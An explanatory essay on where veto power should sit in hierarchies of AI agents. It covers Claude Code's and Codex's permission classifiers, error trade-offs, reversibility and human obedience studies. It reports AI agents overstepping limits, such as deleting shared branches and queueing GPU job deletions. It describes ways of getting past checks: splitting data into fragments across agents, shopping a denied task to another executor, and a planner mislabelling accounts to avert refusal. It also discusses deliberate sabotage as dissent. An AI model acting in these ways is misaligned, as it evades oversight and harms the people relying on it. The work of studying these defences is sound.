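# Where veto power should sit in hierarchies of AI agents

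## How a chain of AI agents works and what a veto in it is

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal with tools that let it, for example, search files, run commands, change a database or send a message. In a hierarchy of agents, a planner breaks a goal into tasks and hands them to executors, the agents that carry them out. A human supervisor above them is responsible for the system and can direct or stop it. Many systems also have an enforcer, a separate agent or mechanism that checks actions against rules and can block them, but does none of the tasks itself.

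A veto is the power to stop an order before an agent carries it out, but not to replace it with another. The planner, executor, enforcer and human supervisor can each hold one, and designers have to decide who should, on what grounds and with what safeguards. The choice matters most when nobody can undo the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give deleting a database, executing a financial trade and sending an external email as examples of such tasks, and argue that they need stricter controls than, say, drafting an email.

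### From a goal to an action

Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, works as a hierarchy whenever its main agent delegates. After a user types a goal, the main agent, here the planner, reads what it needs and decides which parts of the work to hand over. It starts a subagent for each part and writes it an instruction. According to Anthropic, each subagent has its own tools, permissions and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). The subagent works by making tool calls, which are text requests, such as a command to delete a folder, that ordinary software executes before returning the outcome. When the subagent finishes, it returns its results to the main agent, which combines them with the rest of the work and answers the user.

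A second model, the classifier, is the enforcer in this system. It runs in auto mode, which became the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and stands in for the user who would otherwise approve each risky step. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier evaluates a delegated task before the subagent starts, checks the subagent's actions as they come, and reviews the whole record of actions at the end. File reads and edits inside the working folder mostly skip the classifier, while shell commands and web requests generally go through it.

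Other developers use the same structure but place the check elsewhere. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, a root agent creates a tree of subagents, sends them messages, waits for them, interrupts them and assembles their findings. Any agent in the tree can request a developer-defined tool, but the developer's own application has to execute the request, so a check placed there is outside the agents' control. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats the split between planner and executor as itself a security measure. The planner fixes the steps before the executor opens any web page or file that might contain hostile instructions, and a person or another program can inspect the plan before work begins. For critical or irreversible steps, such as writing to the live database that customers depend on, it recommends that the system pause until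 a human approves.

Suppose a company runs such a hierarchy on its customer records. The human supervisor asks it to cut storage costs. The planner searches the records, marks 40,000 customer accounts as dormant and orders an executor to delete them. A permission gate stands between the executor and the database, and the supervisor is available to answer questions.

This can happen without anyone being malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

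### Advice, escalation, override and shutdown

People use the word veto loosely for several other powers, and a system can have any of them without having a veto.

Advice, unlike a veto, leaves an order in force. The classifier in Claude Code can give either. Before a subagent starts, the classifier can refuse the task, which prevents the work. If it finds a problem after the subagent has finished, the software only adds a warning to the top of the results and passes them to the planner. An executor that replies "some of these accounts were in use last month" and then deletes them anyway has also given advice.

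Escalation passes a disputed order to someone with more authority or information. When the Claude Code classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The blocks are vetoes, and the handover to the user is an escalation. Escalations and vetoes usually belong together, because an escalation protects little unless something pauses the order until an answer arrives. If the executor reports its doubts but keeps deleting while the supervisor reads the message, most of the accounts may be gone before the supervisor replies.

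An override is an authorised party's decision to let an order go ahead despite a veto. A Claude Code user can open a list of recently denied actions and retry one with manual approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower override in Codex, the company's coding agent, where the user may approve one exact action for one retry. A separate reviewer agent then reviews the action again, with the user's approval included in its context, and can still deny it if the policy says users may not overturn that kind of denial. The strength of a veto therefore depends a good deal on the rules for overriding it.

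A veto blocks one order and leaves the agent free to do the rest of its work, whereas shutdown stops the agent. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses "sovereign veto" for humanity's standing power to modify, cap, suspend or terminate an AI agent or its goal, which is much wider than the power to block an order. Codex has both powers. Its reviewer denies single actions, and after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, the software interrupts the agent's whole turn.

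An agent can even veto a request to shut down. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent directs several teammates. When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can agree, or it can reject the request and explain why. But the user can also stop the teammate with a keystroke, which the teammate cannot veto.

### Four places where a veto can sit

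The planner has the widest view, with the user's own words and the results from every executor, and it can easily stop an order by withdrawing it. But in the example the planner itself marked the accounts as dormant, so its veto would be a check on its own judgement. A planner's veto is more useful when executors submit their own plans. Even then, the plans may not be reviewed. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate working in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves it on arrival without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks.

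An executor is closest to the facts. When it opens the records, it might find that several thousand of the "dormant" accounts hold unspent credit. But it tends to lack the purpose behind the order, because Anthropic does not carry the lead's conversation history over to its teammates, and they have only what the lead wrote down. An executor's refusal also covers only its own work. The planner could give the same task to another executor, which is why Anthropic's rules bar a teammate that was denied an action from relaying it to another teammate to get around the check.

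Executors may not refuse often enough. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They expect today's models to comply with anything that does not trigger a hard safety rule, so each agent in a long chain would pass a bad order along without questioning it. They argue by analogy with human organisations and report no experiment on how wide the zone is.

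An enforcer can block any action that passes through it, whichever agent requested it. It can also be hard to persuade. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and its tool outputs before the classifier reads the transcript, so that neither the agent's arguments nor instructions in a hostile web page can influence the decision. The classifier therefore lacks the information the executor got from its tools. If the user never named a particular job, for instance, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. At the gate in the example, a classifier of this kind would receive the supervisor's request and the delete command, but not the records that show unspent credit. The Codex reviewer receives tool outputs and can look things up, though it rarely does.

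Many actions never reach an enforcer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

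Permission checks also miss some harms. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) found that an enforcer that checks who owns the resource an agent is acting on can stop the agent from tampering with another agent's work. But it can't stop the first agent from using its own resources to harm the other, for example by exaggerating the urgency of its own task to take a shared slot.

Steps that look harmless one at a time can also add up to harm. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records into harmless-looking fragments and spread them across agents, so that a later agent could reassemble a record and send it where policy forbade. A checker that read the fragments one at a time let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that read them together let through none. The fragments were built for the experiment, so these figures are weak evidence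 of how often this happens in ordinary work. But the same thing could easily happen with the dormant accounts, since a gate that allows up to 500 deletions per command would pass all 40,000 in eighty batches.

The human supervisor is the only one of the four whose authority does not come from someone else in the chain. Supervisors can reject a single action, a plan or the goal itself, and they may know things that no agent has on record, such as a promise to customers. But their attention is limited. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about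 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real supervisor would, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with the study's results.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. This suggests that a supervisor would give more thought to a plan such as "delete every account with no recent login" than to the fortieth command in a row. It does not prove that people catch more harm in plans, since many rejections are probably about taste or scope.

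### Refusing a planner and refusing a person

An executor's refusal can have two different effects, depending on whose order it was. A planner has only the authority that the human supervisor delegated to it. The supervisor in the example asked for lower storage costs and never mentioned deleting customers. If the executor refuses and the question goes back to the supervisor, the refusal protects the supervisor's authority from a planner that exceeded its instructions.

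The refusal would mean something different if the supervisor had read the list, understood the consequences and ordered the deletion. An executor that still refused would be putting its own judgement above that of the person responsible for the accounts, and so limiting human authority. That might be right for some orders, and AI developers publish rules on when their models may do it, but it needs a much stronger justification than refusing to act on a planner's guess.

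The two orders can look identical to the executor. Anthropic explains that inside a subagent the planner's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the tasks "look fully authorized". The classifier therefore checks a task when the planner delegates it, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice. In agent teams, the software also identifies a message from another Claude session as such to the receiving agent, and the classifier treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted.

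Even with such labels, a planner may faithfully pass on an order from the human supervisor, and an executor that refuses it has refused a human without knowing it. To tell whether an order came from the supervisor, the veto holder needs a record of the supervisor's words that the planner cannot change.

### False vetoes and missed orders

A veto holder can make two kinds of error. A false veto blocks a sound order, as when the gate stops the deletion of accounts whose owners asked for their removal. A missed order is a harmful order that the veto holder lets through, as when the gate allows the planner to delete 40,000 accounts that customers still want.

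Reducing one error tends to increase the other because sound and harmful orders often look alike. Both of those deletions reach the gate as a long list of accounts and a delete command. The veto holder has to decide how suspicious an order must look before blocking it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful orders but also more sound ones.

Anthropic's published figures for its two-stage classifier show the trade-off between false vetoes and missed dangerous actions. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions that overeager agents had attempted in real sessions. The second stage reasons at more length, but only about the actions that the first stage flagged. With both stages in place, false vetoes fell to 0.4% and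 missed dangerous actions rose to 17%. The second stage can't reduce misses because it can only release actions that the first stage flagged. The 17% is a rough figure because the set contained only 52 dangerous actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. A request to "cut storage costs" could mislead a gate about the dormant accounts in the same way.

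Measuring only one kind of error can make an enforcer look better than it is. An enforcer that refuses everything never misses a harmful order, but it also prevents the system from getting anything done. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair each forbidden action with a similar one that the task requires, and count a success only when the system blocks the forbidden action and completes the required one. A reviewer that judged content by type, such as whether a value looked sensitive, had no successes. It withheld most of what it should have, but also withheld the values that the team was allowed to use. Identifying each value and its permission, and enforcing the decision with a fixed mechanism, raised the success rate to roughly 99%.

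The trade-off is therefore tightest when the veto holder's information stays the same. Better information can reduce one error without increasing the other. The checker that read the fragments together stopped every forbidden action and still allowed as many of the required ones as before. But more text can also make decisions worse. When Anthropic let its classifier also read the agent's messages and tool outputs, it did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the decision. When the classifier had only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

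## Working out which orders should be open to veto

A veto is worth having on a type of order if it prevents more loss than it causes. For a single veto holder, five quantities decide this:

- p, the share of orders that are harmful
- d, the chance that the holder vetoes a harmful order
- f, the chance that the holder vetoes a sound order
- L, the loss from a harmful order that goes ahead
- C, the cost of blocking a sound order, for example through delay or repeated work

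An order has a chance p of being harmful, and the holder then has a chance d of preventing the loss L. The veto therefore saves p·d·L per order on average. The order has a chance 1 − p of being sound, and the holder then blocks it with chance f, at a cost of C. The veto pays when the savings exceed the cost of the false vetoes:

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·C

Harmful orders that the veto misses appear on neither side of the comparison because they would have done the same damage without a veto. If the check takes time or money, that time or money belongs on the right side.

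Suppose a veto holder blocks 80% of harmful orders and 2% of sound ones, and each false veto costs $200. It checks 100,000 orders, of which 100 are harmful and would cost $500,000 each. The holder stops 80 of these, which saves $40 million. It also blocks about 2,000 sound orders, which costs about $400,000. The net gain is about $396 per order checked.

If the same holder reviews 100,000 routine orders, of which only one is harmful and would cost $10,000, the veto saves $8,000 on average. False vetoes still cost $400,000, for a net loss of about $4 an order. With these error rates, a veto on $10,000 mistakes pays only if more than about one order in 2,000 is harmful. For $500,000 mistakes, the threshold is about one in 100,000.

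Banning all the $500,000 orders would gain about $300 per order compared with letting them all through, because the expected loss from each ($500) exceeds the cost of blocking it. The veto therefore gains only about $96 more per order than a ban. The rule is also based on averages, so a company that could not survive a single $500,000 loss should give that loss more weight.

### How false vetoes add up

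Even a low rate of false vetoes can stop most long, sound plans. If the veto holder checks every step and wrongly vetoes 2% of sound ones, it will stop about 64% of sound fifty-step plans at least once (1 − 0.98^50). This assumes that the errors are independent. If the holder keeps misreading the same kind of command, the false vetoes will be concentrated in fewer plans.

If a classifier wrongly vetoes 0.4% of sound steps, the rate Anthropic reports for its own, about 18% of sound fifty-step plans would lose at least one step. People can make this error much more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied every action in an agent's simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, but also 5.9% of those it required. At that rate, about 95% of sound fifty-step plans would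 lose at least one step.

The damage from a false veto depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent receives the denial with a reason and looks for another way to proceed, so Anthropic estimates that a false veto results in a single retry. In other setups, the work may not get done. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a guard to Claude Code, which raised the share of adversarial steps handled correctly from 25% to 62.7% but reduced completion of harmless tasks from 49% to 42%. Of 300 runs, 129 became safer, though 29 of those also lost some harmless work. Another 25 lost harmless work without becoming safer.

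A veto holder that checks fifty steps would need a false-veto rate of about 0.04% per step to keep false vetoes to 2% of whole plans. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit for the whole run instead. It records the highest alarm score in each past successful run, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs, say 5%, would ever cross it. A developer needs at least 59 successful runs to have 95% confidence in that 5% limit, and future runs have to resemble them. The method predicts wrong answers rather than harmful orders, but a veto holder that scores each order for suspicion could use the same procedure. Its threshold would be higher than one set for each step alone, so it would miss more harmful orders.

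### Checking the plan or every step

The alternative is to check the plan once, which costs about $4 per sound plan in false vetoes at the same 2% error rate and $200 per false veto. Checking each of the fifty steps produces an average of one false veto per sound plan, which costs $200. Checking every step therefore has to prevent at least $196 more harm per plan than checking once.

Step checks are easy to justify when the stakes are high. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss, about 5% of plans contain a harmful step and the expected loss is over $24,000 a plan. The step checks then pay for themselves if they catch one more of every hundred harmful plans than the plan check does. If each step has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is only $5 a plan, and even catching every harmful order would not justify $200 of false vetoes.

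A designer can also place a few checks along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to put them by weighing the time a user needs to confirm the work against the time needed to find the first error and redo everything after it. They work backwards from the last step. In a five-step example, once the user has verified the first step, the model puts checks after the second and third and lets the last two, which are fairly reliable, run together. In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

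However, the model measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. Nobody can undo the deletion of a customer's only record, so any check has to come before the deletion.

### Checking early or late

An early veto is easy to act on. If the supervisor rejects "delete every account with no recent login" while it is still a line in a plan, nobody has to undo anything. But the supervisor is judging an intention, and cannot tell from the plan which accounts the search will return or that some of them hold unspent credit.

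A check just before execution can include the actual command and the list of accounts, but it still has to predict the result. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a framework for reviewing agents' actions, instructs its checker to explain the likely consequence using only what is visible at that point. Waiting also doesn't always reduce false vetoes. In tests on agents that control robots, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that one safety model, Llama Guard, raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked at the perception stage and 18.4% at the later planning stage.

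The bigger problem with a late check is that stopping can itself do harm. Pilots face this risk on every takeoff. They must decide whether to stop by the time they reach a speed called V1, because after that the remaining runway may be too short. According to *Takeoff Safety*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for pilots, over 75% of rejected takeoffs begin at 80 knots or less, and these almost never end in an accident. Of the 97 recorded cases up to 2003 in which an aircraft ran off the end of the runway after a rejected takeoff, 55% involved a decision to stop made after V1. In one of these, a cockpit side window opened four knots past V1, the crew rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire. In about half of the 97 cases, the aircraft could have continued the takeoff.

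Airlines therefore require stronger reasons to reject a takeoff as the aircraft's speed rises. Training slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, list eight reasons to reject at low speed, including unusual noises and tyre failure. At high speed they list only two: an engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly.

The decision rule gives the same result for a single order. If the evidence suggests that an order has a chance r of being harmful, a veto makes sense when r·L exceeds (1 − r)·C, or equivalently when r exceeds C/(C + L). With a possible loss (L) of $500,000 and a blocking cost (C) of $200, a 0.04% chance of harm is enough. If stopping late would also cost $500,000, the holder should veto only if it thinks harm is more likely than not.

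Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that even an escalator's stop button can injure riders when someone presses it without cause. Vetoing some orders after an agent has started on them can also do harm. Halting a database migration halfway, for example, may leave a company with neither the old version nor the new one working. Deleting 40,000 accounts in batches is safer to interrupt, since a veto after the first 500 saves the other 39,500, though it does not restore those already deleted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore makes whoever controls the environment responsible for halting an agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

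### Sorting orders by reversibility, harm and urgency

A designer cannot estimate all five quantities for every order but can sort orders by three properties that determine L and C. Reversibility reduces L, because if the agent can undo a mistake, the only losses are the work of repair and any damage done in the meantime. The size of the harm is L itself. Urgency raises C, because blocking an order does more damage when the order cannot wait.

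If an order is easy to undo and can do little harm in the meantime, the drawbacks of a veto will usually outweigh its benefits, and logging the order is enough. A veto holder should check an order before it runs if the order can wait and could do serious harm that is hard to undo. Urgent orders need a decision in advance about how to handle them, since a person may not be able to review them in time.

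*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for software security. It defines urgency by comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time, the agent may act alone only within limits that a person set beforehand, and only if the action is reversible or something independent of the agent can verify it. For example, an agent may cut a live server off from the network if the company has tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise a person must approve. Another factor is whether an attacker could influence the agent's inputs. The paper argues for the scheme but reports no experiment.

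Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly: the system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Restoring a backup cannot recall a sent email, for example. The paper's experiments also showed that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase work that a colleague added later.

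Sorting orders by whether they can be undone can greatly reduce false vetoes. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls and judged only 0.8% irreversible. If a veto holder with a 2% error rate checked only those, fewer than 1% of sound fifty-step plans would meet a false veto, compared with 64% if it checked every step. A more cautious sort prevents fewer false vetoes. Waghmare and Sufi's default policy asks for approval unless an action is read-only or exactly reversible, which would have meant approval for about 22% of the calls in 1,209 harmless recorded runs. At that rate, a fifty-step plan would have about eleven checks and a 20% chance of at least one false veto.

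But categories help only if they settle some decisions in advance. Yan had another group of 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" ahead of time for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The categories may have been too broad for people to commit to "allow" or "never", since "delete something" covers both a scratch file and a customer's account.

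In the running example, a finer classification would treat the planner's orders differently from one another, even though they all serve the same goal. The last row adds an urgent order for comparison.

| Order | Can the agent undo it? | Harm if wrong | Can it wait? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the records for old logins | Nothing to undo | Low | Yes | No veto |
| Mark 40,000 accounts as dormant | Yes, if it saves the old values | Low | Yes | No veto, but keep a log |
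| Email the owners that their accounts will close | No | Moderate | Yes | Check before sending |
| Delete the 40,000 accounts | Only from a full copy | High | Yes | Check before the first batch |
| Move old logs off a disk that is about to fill up | Yes | Low | No | Act within preset limits |

The classification should apply to the whole deletion rather than to each batch. The planner can also change the category by changing what it orders. If it proposes hiding the accounts for ninety days before deleting them, most mistakes become easy to fix. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preferring drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. Hiding the accounts is still not perfectly reversible, because a customer who cannot log in may take their business elsewhere.

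### Which inputs are measurable

A developer can estimate d and f from test cases, but the estimates depend heavily on which cases are used. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) found that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own sample, partly because some file edits never reached the classifier. In the same tests, auto mode blocked 19.8% of sound actions, about the same share as of harmful ones, so its vetoes on those tasks were no better than random refusals.

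A company can partly measure C too, by counting retries, abandoned tasks and hours of delay, and by timing the checks. Each check took Yan's participants about eight seconds when they had to approve everything.

The share of harmful orders is much harder to estimate because harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one order in 100,000 is harmful, a company would need to observe about 300,000 orders in a row without harm and be sure of noticing any harm that occurred. Published incident rates can mislead. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, but only among sessions its safety systems had already flagged.

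L is mostly a guess. One agent at Anthropic tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The company could price the lost computing time, but the harm from delaying its research is far less certain. Reversibility is also partly a matter of opinion. When Sufi used an AI to help review 148 of the ratings in Waghmare and Sufi's list of tools, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. A company can judge reversibility better by rehearsing the recovery before relying on it.

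Rough guesses of the costs are often good enough. Suppose 3,000 of the dormant accounts hold $50 of credit each, so a wrong deletion would cost $150,000, and keeping all the accounts for another day costs $20 in storage. The holder should then block the deletion for a day unless it is more than 99.98% sure that the order is sound. If the true loss were only $15,000, the holder would still need to be about 99.9% sure.

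## Giving the veto to the agents that carry out the work

The agents that carry out the work are natural candidates for a veto because they come across facts that the planner missed. For example, an agent told to delete dormant accounts may find that some of them hold unspent credit. The planner could ask for a full report before ordering the deletion, but it would have to know in advance which facts to ask about. An agent with a veto can stop when it finds something the planner did not anticipate.

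Armies give junior officers discretion for much the same reason. The US Army manual FM 100-5, quoted in The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013), puts decisions at "the lowest practical level" because centralising them slows action. The Army also expects commanders to state the purpose of an order simply and clearly, which lets subordinates judge the local facts against it. A veto grants less power than this. An officer who finds a bridge destroyed may choose another route, but an executor with only a veto can stop the deletion without being able to merge the accounts instead.

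### How the prospect of refusal changes orders

A veto can also stop bad orders from being given, even if it is never used. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) analyses a hierarchy of two people. An informed decision maker selects a project, and an implementer, who may know nothing about its merits, carries it out. Both have their own preferences about the projects, and success depends on both selection and execution. The paper works out when the organisation benefits if the two have different preferences.

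Suppose a planner can cut storage costs by deleting old accounts or by compressing old log files, and only one of these will turn out to be right. The planner favours deletion, and values a successful deletion at 10 and a successful compression at 6 (the numbers here are invented). On the evidence, compression has a 60% chance of being right and deletion has a 40% chance. If the executor does both jobs equally well, the planner expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 from deletion and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 from compression, so it orders the deletion, which is probably a mistake.

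Now suppose the executor prefers compression, and does 90% of compressions properly but only 70% of deletions. The planner's expected value falls to 2.8 for deletion and 3.24 for compression, so it orders the compression, which has a 54% chance of success. If the executor instead preferred deletion, as the planner does, and did 90% of deletions and 70% of compressions properly, the planner would order the deletion, which would have a 36% chance of success.

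Disagreement lowers the success rate when the planner's favourite is also the better choice. If the evidence gives deletion a 60% chance of being right, the planner orders it with either executor. Deletion then succeeds 54% of the time with the like-minded executor and 42% with the reluctant one. When the two situations are equally common, the reluctant executor does slightly better overall, succeeding 48% of the time compared with 45%. But if it botched half of all deletions, its average would fall to 42%. Landier and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion, that dissent encourages decision makers to use objective information but also reduces the implementer's motivation.

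Their second argument is that dissent makes orders more credible. In the example, a planner with a like-minded executor orders the deletion whatever the evidence, so the executor learns nothing from the order. If the executor is reluctant, the planner orders the deletion only when the evidence supports it. The order is then evidence that deletion is right, which gives the executor more reason to do the work well.

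The resistance in this model is half-hearted work, which Landier and colleagues called "passive resistance" in a 2005 draft. An AI executor should not express disagreement this way, because nobody could tell deliberate sabotage from ordinary failure. An open veto can influence the planner in the same way. If the executor works equally well on both jobs but refuses more than 10% of poorly supported deletion orders, the planner again does better by ordering the compression. Landier and colleagues also modeled a trading floor, where a trader picks an asset and a risk manager can veto the choice, to study when such an arrangement fails.

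It is unclear how well the argument carries over to AI planners. A planner can only adapt to refusals that it expects, and a language model has no record of earlier refusals unless the developer trains it on them or puts them in its instructions. Even a planner that expects refusals could respond in the wrong way. Instead of checking the accounts for credit before ordering the deletion, it might describe them as "verified dormant" so that the executor has less reason to object.

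### When a planner can replace whoever refuses

Even a well-founded refusal has little effect if the planner can hand the job to someone else. Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, model this with a manager and a worker who work together for two periods. The manager can pay to find out which of two actions is right and then order it. The worker may prefer the other action, and the manager cannot force the worker to comply. In the basic version, the manager's only sanction is to dismiss a disobedient worker after the first period. Six quantities determine whether the worker obeys:

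- H, the value to the manager of the right action in one period
- β, the chance that a replacement would share the manager's preferences
- s_P, the manager's cost of replacing the worker
- b, the worker's benefit from doing what they prefer in one period
- s_A, the worker's cost of losing the job
- δ, the weight that both place on the second period, between 0 and 1

The threat of dismissal has to be credible, so replacing the worker must cost less than the manager can expect to gain from it:

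s_P < β·H

The worker also has to fear dismissal enough to obey. A worker who disobeys gains b at once and pays s_A in the second period, for a total of b − δ·s_A. A worker who obeys gives up b in the first period but keeps the job and gains b in the second, which is worth δ·b now. Obedience is the better choice when:

s_A > b(1 − δ)/δ

Suppose the right action is worth $100,000 to the manager and half of all replacements would share the manager's preferences. The manager will then dismiss a disobedient worker only if a replacement costs less than $50,000. If the worker's own preference is worth $10,000 and δ is 0.9, the worker obeys if losing the job would cost more than about $1,100.

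When either condition fails, the manager has to leave the decision to the worker or give an order that a dissenting worker will ignore. Workers therefore gain discretion if they are expensive to replace or can easily find other work, even if they know nothing that the manager doesn't. As expected, Marino and colleagues found in a national survey of organisations that workers had more autonomy if they were expensive to replace or had good opportunities elsewhere.

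AI executors have almost none of this bargaining power. A planner can start another subagent in seconds, so s_P is close to zero and the first condition nearly always holds. The second condition hardly applies, because an AI executor has no other job to look for and its obedience comes from training. Its refusal therefore binds the planner only if software enforces it. Once one executor refuses to delete the accounts, the permission gate should block the same deletion by every other executor until someone with the authority to decide has reviewed the dispute. Otherwise the planner can keep asking executors until one agrees.

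The model also implies that when a manager has to leave decisions to workers, it matters more that they share the organisation's aims, and raw ability matters less, than when they only follow orders. A developer who gives executors a veto likewise needs AI models with good judgement, not just ones that can run the commands cheaply.

### How often people refuse

Experiments on obedience suggest that many people carry on even when they could stop with little harm to themselves, whereas the economic models assume that people refuse when it is in their interest. In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter ordered each of 40 participants to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a "learner" in what looked like a study of learning. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The generator had 30 switches, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock".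 Of the participants, 26 went to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier. The psychiatrists Milgram consulted had expected only about one person in a thousand to go that far, according to his later essay *The Perils of Obedience*.

That 65% is the baseline result, and obedience varied widely with the set-up. Scientific American reports that Milgram described 18 variants in a 1974 book. When participants sat in the same room as the learner and watched the shocks, 40% obeyed to the end. When they helped with the procedure but someone else pressed the lever, nearly all carried on. In another variant, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and most real participants stopped too.

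The Milgram variant in which someone else pressed the lever is the closest to a hierarchy of agents. One executor may compile the list of accounts, a second write the command and a third run it. If AI agents behave at all like Milgram's participants, the first two are less likely to refuse than the third, although they may be the ones that read the records.

Two hospital experiments suggest that people are also more likely to refuse an order when they understand what it involves and can talk to colleagues. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor phoned hospital wards and told nurses to give an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. Nearly all the nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar order with a drug the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues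 first, and most refused. Because both conditions changed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Formal permission to object is often not enough. In a 1994 review of major airline accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that crew members had often failed to challenge captains' errors. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop unsafe work, but on the day of the 2010 blowout, the crew did not recognise the danger. They accepted a harmless explanation for abnormal pressure test readings and continued working.

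### How often AI executors refuse

An AI executor may defer to rank because it learned from human writing and then from training that rewards following instructions, even though developers have no reason to give it a career to protect or make it feel awkward about contradicting a superior. Three studies from 2026 measured how rank and pressure affect what language models do.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models roles from 14 unequal pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In each conversation, one agent made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from superiors and 5.2% of requests from subordinates. All six models complied more often with superiors, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

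The effect is small, and GPT-5 refused more than nine requests in ten from either rank. Some requests were as mild as "Tell me a dirty joke", and the agents only replied in text, so they could not take harmful actions such as deleting a database. Another GPT-5 model judged whether each reply complied, and human annotators agreed with such judgements only about 80% of the time. Errors of that size make the exact rates unreliable, but they would not by themselves explain why the gap was in the same direction in all six models.

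An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect than rank. When the prompt described harmful compliance and told GPT-5 to avoid it, compliance fell to 0.3% with superiors and 0.2% with subordinates. The same instruction was much less effective on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which still complied with 6.8% and 8.2% of superiors' requests. A developer who relies on such an instruction to make executors refuse therefore has to test it on the model that will carry out the work.

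Rank had a larger effect on harmless questions of judgement. In Barkett (2026), *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, each rated how positive a film review was. They then saw each other's ratings and could change their own. When the prompt called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior did so in 24%. Differences in competence could not justify the junior's deference, because the two copies had the same abilities.

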